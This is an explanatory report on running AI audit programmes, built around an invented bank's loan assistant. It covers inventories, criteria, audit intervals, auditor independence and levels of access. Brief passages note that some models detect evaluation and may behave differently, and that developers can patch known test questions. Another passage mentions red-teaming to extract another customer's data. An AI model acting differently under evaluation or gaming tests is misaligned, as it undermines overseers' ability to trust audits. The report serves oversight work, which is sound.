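# Auditing AI systems regularly and using user reports to find technical vulnerabilities

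## What an AI audit programme is and what it looks for

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against stated criteria that produces recorded findings. A criterion is a requirement specific enough that a test can show the system failing it, such as "quotes the interest rate in force that day". "Gives good advice" is too vague. An audit programme is an organisation's standing arrangement for deciding which of its systems to audit, when to audit them, who does the work and what happens to the findings. It can also draw on user reports, which are complaints, ratings, bug reports and disclosures from anyone outside the team that runs the system.

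AI auditing owes more to social science than to accountancy. In an audit study, two testers who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers compare how the landlord treats them. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes how Sandvig and colleagues applied this method to algorithms in 2014. Airlines had done something similar decades earlier. American Airlines developed the booking system SABRE in 1960, and rival carriers noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results. They compiled the evidence, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it termed display bias. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist who tells this story in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), says AI auditing differs greatly from financial auditing because a company under financial audit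 has to hand over its records, while most AI auditors work from the outside without the company's cooperation. An organisation has easier access when it audits its own systems.

Metaxa also co-wrote *Auditing AI*, a 2026 MIT Press book published under the name Marquand House Collective. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes the book's definition of an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the main claims people make about an AI system, or of the expectations and standards that apply to it. The choice of standard can decide the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) revisits the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants, because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied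 that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same risk in every group. An auditing tool later confirmed both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. Readers therefore need to know which criterion an audit used before they interpret its findings. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, argues that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance.

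### An invented bank

In an invented example, a bank has a loan-advice assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a month, 4,000 (2%) of them in Polish. The assistant can call a tool that looks up customer accounts. The bank's tolerance (the highest failure rate it has decided in advance to accept) is 1% materially wrong answers. If each conversation contains one answer about a loan, that allows up to 2,000 materially wrong answers a month.

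Diakopoulos sorts audits by who carries them out, what they check, how they check it and when, and the bank has to decide all four. Deciding what to check means choosing both the criteria and the scope, which may be the model alone, the finished product or the way the organisation governs it. Auditors most often collect pairs of inputs and outputs and look for patterns, but they may also review code, simulate users or study conversations that real people have donated. Audits can take place before launch, after a particular event, at fixed intervals or continuously.

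Internal auditors work for the organisation that runs the system and can usually see most of its workings. Commissioned auditors are outsiders whom the organisation hires, and they get whatever access it agrees to give them. Uninvited outside auditors, such as journalists, academics and campaigners, test a system mostly by giving it inputs and recording its outputs.

### Evaluation, monitoring and red-teaming

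Most AI systems go through some testing before release, but this is not the same as an audit. A typical one-off evaluation runs a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, in a controlled setting. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, gives several reasons why this is too little. The same input can produce different outputs at different times. Real users behave in ways that no test setting reproduces, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. The bank's assistant might pass every test in January and fail in March because the bank changed its loan products in February.

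The terms are not settled, though. Diakopoulos would call a check by the bank's own product team an "evaluation" or "assurance", whatever its timing, because the team is not independent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also prefers "assurance", but because "audit" suggests occasional inspections that follow outside pressure or a failure, while the paper calls for continuing improvement. A standing programme answers much of that objection if each round's findings shape the next.

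Monitoring is the broadest of these terms. Rao and colleagues use it for any measurement, possibly continuous, of a system that is at least partly in working use. They divide it into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people. By that definition, an audit of a deployed system is one form of monitoring. In practice, an audit differs from other monitoring because it has to end in a finding against a criterion, which somebody then has to deal with. A dashboard at the bank might show hourly response times and the share of conversations that customers abandon, without anyone ever deciding whether the assistant is good enough.

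Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A red-teamer at the bank might spend a day trying to get the assistant to reveal another customer's balance. One success proves that the weakness exists, but the bank could not estimate from even twenty successes how often ordinary customers run into it, because the tester chose cases that looked likely to fail. Red-teaming can form part of an audit. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends including it in the management system set out in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. The system follows a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. A company that already runs other ISO systems can reuse its audit calendar and review meetings, so that red-teaming no longer depends on one enthusiastic employee.

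### What auditors are looking for

"Flaw", "incident", "hazard" and "vulnerability" are common terms in this field, and people often use them interchangeably. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines them as part of its design for a shared system for reporting AI faults. "Flaw" is the broadest term, covering any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An "incident" is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers tend to use the first word and security specialists the second.

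Suppose the bank's account tool identifies customers by name and date of birth alone. The flaw exists from the day the tool goes live, but the incident happens when one person sees another's balance. A safety engineer would worry about two customers who share both details, and a security specialist would worry about a thief who has learned someone else's. In this report, a "technical vulnerability" is a weakness in the model, data, code or surrounding system that can lead to wrong, unsafe or insecure behaviour, whether by accident or through attack.

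Such weaknesses can occur almost anywhere. Vadlamani and colleagues say that model evaluations commonly overlook data, including how developers collected it and whether it represents different groups well. At the bank, the Polish version of the fee schedule might be a year out of date, and even a sound model would then give wrong answers from it.

Metaxa's laboratory found a weakness in the models themselves. The researchers asked chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, about abortion law and compared thousands of responses with the law in each US state. Average accuracy was around 78%, but it ranged from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota and was lower in states with more restrictions. Testing outputs cannot establish why, though gaps in the training data may well be part of the reason. The average hid the worst results, and the same could happen at the bank. If a quarter of the Polish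 conversations produced a materially wrong answer, that would be 1,000 a month but only 0.5% of the total, so the assistant could still be within its 1% tolerance.

Bugs in the software around a model can make a good model look bad. In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed its programming assistant, Claude Code, to clear the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug made the software clear it again on every later turn of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd decisions.

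The serving infrastructure, the machines and software that deliver a model's answers, can fail separately from the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August 2025 that sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its machines later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.

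Connected tools and services bring their own weaknesses, and the organisation that depends on them may have little control over them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. The bank's account tool is a broadly similar dependency.

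Auditors have paid much less attention to these outer layers. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI were aimed at the model and only 3% at the full system. The review by Davis and colleagues, whose searches ended in November 2024, found 58 documents on auditing how the parts of AI systems fit together. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one. So the bank will have to put together its own procedure for auditing the whole assistant, because it cannot adopt a well-tried one.

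### The working cycle

In outline, the work runs in this order:

1. List the systems. The bank writes down every AI system it runs, along with the models, data sources and tools each one depends on.
2. Set the scope. It picks the systems and criteria for this round, and fixes the tolerance before anyone has seen a result.
3. Test. Auditors run prepared cases and check a selection of real conversations.
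4. Collect user reports. These arrive all the time, so the bank needs somewhere to put them between audits as well as during them.
5. Confirm the faults. Someone tries to reproduce each suspected failure and find its cause. A failed attempt does not prove the customer wrong.
6. Repair. The remedy may be a corrected document, a code change, a different model or the removal of a feature.
7. Retest. Auditors use fresh cases, because a repair can fit the old ones too closely, and they check that it has broken nothing else.
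8. Repeat, on schedule or sooner if the system changes.

Outside auditors follow a rather different sequence. Ojewale and colleagues, whose work Kun summarises, interviewed experts, reviewed 435 audit-related tools and identified seven stages. Auditors first discover possible harms and choose the norms to apply. They then gather information in two ways, analyse performance, communicate the results and press for change. Kun notes that no stage corresponds neatly to updating the AI system, which is understandable because outsiders cannot rewrite someone else's software. The bank has less excuse for stopping at the report, since it can update its own system. In 2022, people consulted by the UK regulators said that too little action sometimes follows an audit.

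Results from repeated audits can also be hard to compare. If the bank measures 1.2% wrong answers in one round and 0.8% in the next (invented figures again), the assistant may have improved, or the bank may have changed its questions or how it marks the answers. The risk of misreading the results grows when AI agents help with the audit, because those agents change too. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) therefore recommends recording each version of the auditing agents and their prompts, and evaluating them periodically alongside the system under audit.

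### Why audits and user reports find different faults

Auditors can vary their questions and add thousands more, but each test starts from somebody's idea of how people use the system or how it might break. User reports come from conditions nobody planned for. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their own systems, particularly when people use them in settings the developers never considered. At the bank, a customer might paste in a letter in Polish, ask about it in English and come back to the conversation after lunch. The system might handle each of these in a separate test, but auditors could easily overlook the combination.

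Both Anthropic cases fit this pattern. The Claude Code bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. In the 2025 case, the company's evaluations missed the decline users were describing, partly because the model often recovered well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic credits user reports with helping to isolate the causes. The cases show that extensive testing can miss a problem customers have already noticed. However, they are one company's accounts of its own failures and cover only faults that were eventually found, so they don't indicate how many faults both methods miss.

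On both occasions, however, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. In 2025, several weeks passed between the first complaints and a formal investigation.

Users also miss problems that auditors can catch. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion law presumably does not know the law, so they are badly placed to spot a wrong answer. Metaxa's group found the pattern across states because it had first assembled a reference set of correct answers, which no individual user would have. If the bank's assistant misinforms a borrower about an early-repayment fee, the borrower may discover the mistake years later, when the loan ends, or may pay the fee and never know.

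## Deciding what to audit and how often

An organisation starts with an inventory of its AI systems, because any system missing from it will be left out of the later steps. The organisation then ranks the listed systems, writes criteria for the ones it will audit, decides where each system begins and ends, and schedules the audits.

### Building the inventory

New York City publishes an inventory of this kind every year. A city law requires agencies to report their "algorithmic tools", and *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026) lists the ones they used in 2025. A tool qualifies if it analyses data with AI or a similar method and makes or helps to make decisions that materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or access to services. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 the year before,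 and the other 39 reported none.

The agencies supply these figures themselves, and state auditors have twice criticised the city's oversight of AI. Tom DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, published the first audit in 2023. According to The Forum, a local newspaper, officials at the Department of Buildings told the auditors that they had no policies on AI because they did not use it. Yet the department let its façade inspectors use AI tools to look for defects, and did not require them to disclose it. The department reports no tools in the city's list for 2025. That may be correct if the inspectors' tools don't count as the department's own, but the list doesn't show that AI is used in façade inspections.

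DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports some progress by the city, including definitions of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI and a steering committee. But the city still had no complete inventory, relied on agencies to report their own tools, and carried out risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis". Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially implemented each of the three 2023 recommendations, and that officials still did not agree on what counts as AI.

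The city's technology office replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools. The 56% rise in one year could mean that agencies use more AI, that they report it better, or both, and only an independent check could show which.

Self-reporting can also fill an inventory with trivia. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) cites an entry from the Department of Environmental Protection, which used a free version of Google's Gemini to make the icon for a noise-reporting app. The same department also lists street cameras that help staff decide whether to issue a summons for a loud exhaust. The icon does not seem to meet the city's third condition, and anyone planning audits from the list would have to separate the two kinds of entry by hand.

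The New York City Council (2025) responded to the wider problem with the GUARD Act, a package of bills that creates an independent office to audit agencies' tools and investigate public complaints. The city was due to set up the office by June 2026. In August, City & State reported that the office had six budgeted positions but found no announcement about its work.

A bank can avoid some of this by asking its departments what their software does, rather than whether they "use AI", and comparing the answers with supplier invoices, software licences and network traffic. It should also look more closely at a few of the departments that report nothing. Each system's entry should list its owner, purpose, model and version, data sources, connected tools, user groups, and the dates of its last change and last audit. The bank will need most of these details when it decides what should trigger a new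 audit.

### Ranking by severity and reach

Few organisations can audit everything thoroughly. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, includes procedures for matching the amount of risk management to an organisation's tolerance for risk. In practice, that means ranking systems by how badly a failure could hurt someone and how many people it could affect.

Ranking systems by severity multiplied by reach can put the wrong one first. Suppose the bank also runs a fraud filter that freezes 3,000 accounts a month and a branch finder that answers 100,000 questions a month about opening hours (invented, like the loan assistant). A customer with a frozen account may miss a rent payment, while a customer with the wrong opening hours wastes a trip. If the bank gives the filter 5 out of 5 for severity and the branch finder 1, the filter scores 15,000 and the branch finder 100,000. The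 bank would do better to sort by severity first, then by reach within each level. It should also consider whether it can undo the harm, because an apology and a refund will settle many wrong fees but won't make a leaked balance private again.

The same logic applies to cases within one system. New York's child-welfare agency can give an extra quality review to about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation. It uses a predictive model to pick the cases where a child seems most likely to suffer severe harm. Such a model should also be near the top of the inventory, because a fault in it would send reviewers to the wrong families.

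Some experimental evidence supports auditing risky cases first. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated a hospital in which AI agents allocated scarce beds and other agents audited the decisions. The simulation used pairs of patients who differed in only one characteristic, such as nationality or religion, so any difference in treatment within a pair counted as bias. When the auditing agents could review only one decision per time step, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased outcomes. With the same capacity, they reviewed 91.7% after Arslan reordered the queue to start with refusals and with decisions whose written reasons named a protected characteristic.

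This was a small simulation with a single older model, GPT-4o-mini. The share of biased outcomes that the auditors caught also rose, from 56.2% to 79.2%, but that increase could be due to chance. A ranking can miss problems that its warning signs don't pick up, so the bank should keep some audit time for systems and cases that look safe.

### Writing criteria and questioning the objective

A usable criterion specifies what counts as a failure, where the correct answer comes from, which cases it covers and how many failures the organisation will accept. The bank's tolerance of 1% materially wrong answers is of little use until someone defines "materially wrong", for example as misstating a fee, rate or deadline the customer could act on. The bank can then write "the assistant states the early-repayment fee in the schedule in force that day" and apply that criterion separately to the Polish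 conversations. Other criteria need different tolerances, and the tolerance for showing one customer's balance to another would presumably be zero.

Criteria like these measure how well a system does its job but can miss that it is doing the wrong job, so auditors also need to check what the developers built it to predict or maximise. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's risk scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

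The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The developers had also excluded race from the inputs. An auditor who checked only that the algorithm predicted equally well for each race and did not use race would have passed it.

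Cost is a poor measure of need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

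The researchers simulated a correction to see how much this mattered. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients automatically qualifying for extra care who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The often-quoted 46.5% comes from a simulation that used facts about patients' health that a working algorithm would have to predict. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group for a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% for one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Changing the objective therefore nearly doubled the share, though the increase was much smaller than in the simulation. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with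 the researchers to try an objective that combined health with cost, which cut its measure of the bias by 84%.

Obermeyer and colleagues could find this because they had the algorithm's objective and inputs, as well as health records that the algorithm did not predict. An audit needs a measure of the real goal that is independent of the system's own target. The dataset need not be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem, used 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, to find which possible objective minimised bias.

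The bank's assistant also has an objective, even if nobody has written it down. Perhaps the product team has been adjusting the assistant so that fewer customers ask for a human adviser. A confident wrong answer prevents those requests just as well as a right one. The auditors should find out which figure the team is trying to improve, and check a sample of the conversations counted as successful to see whether customers got what they needed.

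### Drawing the boundary

The bank now has to decide what "the assistant" includes. The model is the easiest part to test, but customers deal with the model, its instructions, the documents it consults, the account tool and the identity check all at once. Davis and colleagues, whose review found so few established methods for auditing whole systems, sort the places where such systems join up into three kinds, and the bank has examples of each:

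- Between components of one system, as when the Polish fee schedule passes into the model.
- Between the system and its surroundings, as when call-centre staff rely on the assistant's summary of a conversation.
- Between separate AI systems, as when an outside supplier's general-purpose model becomes part of the bank's assistant.

The review's model for this work is aviation, where inspectors test for faults at the level where they occur. If a fault arises only when components work together, tests of single components cannot rule it out. Many AI audits do not follow this rule. One document in the review is presented as an audit of *systems* that classify skin cancers, but it measures only the accuracy of the models. The review also found that suppliers and the companies that build on their models rarely work together to trace a fault from one to the other.

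An experiment on clinical AI gives a more concrete reason to test the assembled system. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) gave teams of five AI agents, all running the same model, 120 cases from real emergency-department records. The agents rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale, first alone and then over two rounds of discussion. A last step turned their answers into one decision. The researchers ran each case in several versions that differed only in the patient's race. They tested 20 set-ups, combining five families of models with four patterns of communication. In all 20, the teams on average treated the Black version of a patient as more urgent than the White version.

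The gaps were small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a level, but consistent: 57 of 60 runs showed a gap in the same direction, and three showed none. Nothing looked wrong in any single record, and the teams were about equally accurate for both groups. The difference appeared only when the researchers compared two versions of the same patient, a method they call a cross-version audit. In a crowded emergency department, treating one patient more urgently delays another, and here the added urgency came from a label rather than the patient's condition.

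The researchers then tried to remove the bias at the last step by deleting every mention of race from its input. The gap changed by at most about 0.02 of a level in any set-up and did not shrink consistently. By then, race had already affected the earlier agents' triage levels and test orders, which looked ordinary. An auditor who examined only the last step would have seen no mention of race in its input and might well have approved it. The agents' explanations would not have helped either. In a rerun with two of the models, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race. This weakens a review queue like Arslan's, which depends partly on such mentions.

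In teams of AI agents that communicated through a central agent, discussion shifted imaging tests towards male patients, although the models had shown no such bias alone. The shift had disappeared by the final decision, so it is less clear that it would have harmed anyone.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the pattern of communication determines whether a team enlarges its members' bias, but the evidence for that is weaker. The agents gave their first answers before any communication, so those answers should not depend on the pattern. Yet for one model, Mistral, the gap in first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 of a level across the four patterns. Chance could therefore explain much of the variation that the paper attributes to team structure. The experiment also used research prototypes and records from a single source. It does establish fairly well that a team of agents does not cancel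 out a bias its members share. Arslan found something similar. Outcomes were biased in 6.9% of pairs when one agent did everything and 6.1% when nine agents divided the work, a difference that could easily be chance.

For the bank, this means testing the complete assistant, from the customer's question to the final answer, with matched pairs of questions. The auditors might ask the same thing in Polish and in English, or on behalf of two customers who differ only in name. They should also list in the audit report what they left out. For example, if the supplier won't let them examine how it trained the model, they should say so, or readers will assume that someone checked.

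### Calendar audits and triggered audits

An audit describes a system as it was when it was tested. The bank can repeat the audit on fixed dates or whenever something important changes. Five kinds of change deserve a new check before they reach customers. The examples here are invented.

| Change | Example at the bank | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier retires the current version | Every criterion, in both languages |
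| New prompt | The product team asks for shorter answers | Answers that need a warning or a condition |
| New data source | The bank replaces its fee schedule | Every type of answer that uses the schedule |
| New tool | The assistant can now move repayment dates | Identity checks, permissions and misuse |
| New user group | Small businesses gain access | The criteria themselves, then business questions |

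Real systems often change in these ways. In 2025 New York's child-welfare agency retrained the model that selects investigations for review, partly because policy changes had altered the data. It also extended the model to families on a separate, more supportive track, who are in effect a new user group. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation recorded both changes in a list dated March 2026. A purely annual process can therefore take up to 14 months to show that a system has changed, and an audit that waited for the list would start even later.

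Triggers work only if somebody notices the change. A supplier may update a model without telling its customers, and some changes happen outside the software, such as a new lending law or customers asking about something new. The bank can ask for notice of updates in its contract and run a small fixed set of questions every day to spot sudden differences. It still needs calendar audits to catch what these measures miss, but a fault that appears the day after one audit can go unnoticed until the next. Most programmes will need both kinds of audit, with the size of a triggered audit in proportion to the change.

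The main standards don't specify how often scheduled audits should happen. ISMS.online, a compliance company, says that clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits "at planned intervals". The standard also requires periodic reviews by management, but IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* notes that organisations can decide what to monitor and measure. The NIST framework calls for continuing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process, with the organisation deciding how often to review it.

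Both documents are mainly about how an organisation manages AI. An internal audit under clause 9.2 would check whether the bank runs the Polish tests its own procedures require, but the bank could pass that audit while the assistant was still giving Polish customers the wrong fee. Some laws do set an audit interval, usually a year, including New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act for the largest online platforms.

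### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Simple arithmetic shows what an interval costs. Suppose audits take place every *T* months, a fault appears at a random moment between two of them, and each audit has a probability *p* of finding it, whatever happened in earlier audits. The average wait for the next audit is *T*/2. On average it takes 1/*p* audits to find the fault, so after the first one there are another 1/*p* − 1 intervals to wait. Adding the two parts gives

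mean delay = *T*/2 + *T* × (1/*p* − 1) = *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2).

With yearly audits that each have a 50% chance of finding the fault, the mean delay is 12 × (2 − 1/2) = 18 months. With quarterly audits of the same quality, it is 4.5 months. The table gives the mean delay in months for other combinations.

| Interval between audits | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 54 | 18 | 7.3 |
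| 3 months | 13.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

A light monthly check that finds only a fifth of faults does as well on this measure as a quarterly audit that finds half. Even a yearly audit that finds every fault would leave each one in place for six months on average. In the invented example, a fault gives 1,000 Polish customers a month a materially wrong answer. If each audit has a 50% chance of finding the fault (*p* = 0.5), customers would receive about 18,000 wrong answers before it was found with yearly audits, and about 4,500 with quarterly audits.

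The formula depends heavily on the assumption that each audit has a new, independent chance of finding any given fault. If the bank asks the same 500 English questions every quarter, every audit will miss a fault that affects only Polish, and more frequent audits won't help. A programme that "finds half of all faults" might have a 50% chance of finding each fault in each audit, or it might always find the same half. Repeating the audit brings the number of undetected faults down towards zero only in the first case. The auditors should therefore change some of their questions in every round, while keeping enough of them fixed to compare results.

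The formula also assumes that the fault stays until someone finds it, but some faults are temporary. A fault that lasts 30 days, about as long as Anthropic's routing error of 2025, has a 30/365 chance, or about 8%, of being present on a single yearly test day. Testing on four evenly spaced days raises the chance to 120/365, or about 33%. If a test has only a 50% chance of detecting a fault that is present, the overall chances of detection are about 4% and 16%.

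More test days would improve these odds, but checking stored conversations costs less. If the bank keeps its records and each quarterly audit samples conversations from the whole three months, a 30-day fault will have left traces in about a third of that period. The auditors then don't have to be testing while the fault is active, though they may still miss it if it affected few customers.

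## Choosing auditors and giving them access

Auditors can sample three months of stored conversations only if someone gives them the records. Their access depends largely on who they are, so the bank needs to choose the auditors and decide what they can see at the same time.

### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Knowledge of the system | Independence | Cost to the bank | Power to obtain evidence |
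|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | High | Low, because the bank controls its pay and careers | Salaries | Broad, unless a senior manager refuses |
| Commissioned firm | Low at first | Moderate, because the bank usually chooses and pays it | Fees and staff time | Whatever the contract allows |
| Regulator | Varies, and specialists may be scarce | High | Staff time | Legal powers |
| Uninvited researcher | Low | High | Almost none | Only what a customer can see |

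Independence matters most when people outside the bank will rely on the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose third-party audits for the companies that build the most capable models. They consider internal audit teams too dependent to give credible assurance on their own. But if the bank mainly wants to find faults, an internal team has an advantage. Its members may already know, for example, that a different department maintains the Polish fee schedule, which an outside firm could take weeks to discover.

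Regulators can demand evidence, but they don't always use that power. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) note in *Access Denied* that data protection authorities may lack the resources for technical audits and typically investigate in other ways. Even simple evidence can be enough. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined an algorithm the tax authority used to detect fraud in childcare claims. The institute had no access to the model, only tables comparing its past decisions for men and women, yet its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

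Uninvited researchers rarely audit banks. In *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023) say this is largely because outsiders usually can't experiment on a lending or hiring system, whereas anyone can open a social media account. They also describe legal threats, including Meta's pressure on the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch to end a study of Instagram. A US court ruled in 2020 that researchers who create fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination are not committing a crime. A company can still sue, and junior researchers often have no university lawyers to help them. The bank could encourage useful outside testing by promising not to sue people who test its assistant in good faith and report what they find.

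### When the audited company pays

An audit firm that the bank chooses and pays has a reason to keep the bank happy. New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools have the same conflict of interest. The best measurement of the damage from such conflicts comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested different rules at 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated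 a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The other 240 plants kept choosing their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated 40,000-rupee cost of doing the work properly.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not simply come from better auditors joining the scheme.

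The plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, although a few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of that. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues report in a later summary that the state government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

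The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. The 2013 paper warns that the findings may not apply to other sectors, while the later summary calls it "reasonable to assume" that adapted versions would work elsewhere.

The more cautious view suits AI better. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and about 10% of the plants had lost a utility connection in the year before the trial. Many AI audits have no such authority behind them. Pollution auditors also share standard instruments, whereas two competent people may disagree about whether an AI system's answer about loans is materially wrong. AI audits are easier to verify in one respect, because a stored conversation stays the same while emissions can change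 between two visits.

The bank can still use parts of the trial's design. The board's audit committee, rather than the product team, could choose the firm and set a fixed fee that covers the work. A second firm could then re-mark a random 20% of the conversations without seeing the original marks. Brundage and colleagues also recommend disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods on staff who move between auditor and client, and limiting how much an audit firm depends on any one client. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Insurers or an industry levy could fund audits instead, but there is little evidence yet on how well this works.

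### What each level of access can reveal

There are roughly four levels of access to a system, and more access at one level doesn't replace access at the others. The faults described below are invented.

| Access | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The assistant quotes different fees in Polish and English | The software labels customers as likely to default, without changing any answer |
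| Logs and outcome data | Polish customers received wrong fees throughout March | The account tool has a dangerous permission that nobody has used yet |
| Code and configuration | The account tool accepts a name and date of birth as proof of identity | The model misreads a correct fee schedule |
| Model internals | The model has kept harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove | The fee schedule is a year out of date |

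In early 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues) argued that auditors need to do more than query a system. Nobody can try every input, and queries don't let auditors test a system's parts separately. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors who can see inside the model can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. They can also train it a little further to see whether suppressed abilities return. The paper also recommended giving auditors the code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

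Its evidence comes from many separate studies, most of them about attacks or methods for interpreting models, rather than from audits of one system at different levels of access. It also acknowledges that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive with the alternatives. The argument is therefore strongest for rare, severe failures. To find wrong loan fees, the bank's auditors would probably learn more from its logs and documents than from the model's internals, which the supplier may refuse to share.

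*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (October 2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query the system, because queries show how it behaves and carry less risk than deeper access. Some audits may still need more. Brundage and colleagues later proposed four levels of confidence that an audit could provide, with access matched to each level. As of January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. By then, some developers had begun to give auditors more than query access. For example, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, test results and descriptions of its safeguards for METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

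### What code adds: the audit of X

Very few auditors read source code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which had inspected code directly. In November 2026 they published an audit of about 615,000 lines of code that X, formerly Twitter, had released from its recommendation system. They began with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the data or service behind it. They also checked whether the released timeline software still used each piece of code.

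The released code shows that X's language model, Grok, can label posts as politically left, right or neutral, and that the software can record how many of each kind it shows to a particular user. Nobody could have discovered this by watching the timeline. Nothing in the code uses the label to rank posts, and the recording is off by default. The code can't show whether X has turned the recording on or what other systems do with the records.

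The code also showed that in 2023 X boosted posts by people who paid for its blue badge, multiplying the posts' scores by four for the author's followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those boosts, but the ranking model still receives the author's badge status. Without access to the model, the auditors couldn't measure how much the badge matters now.

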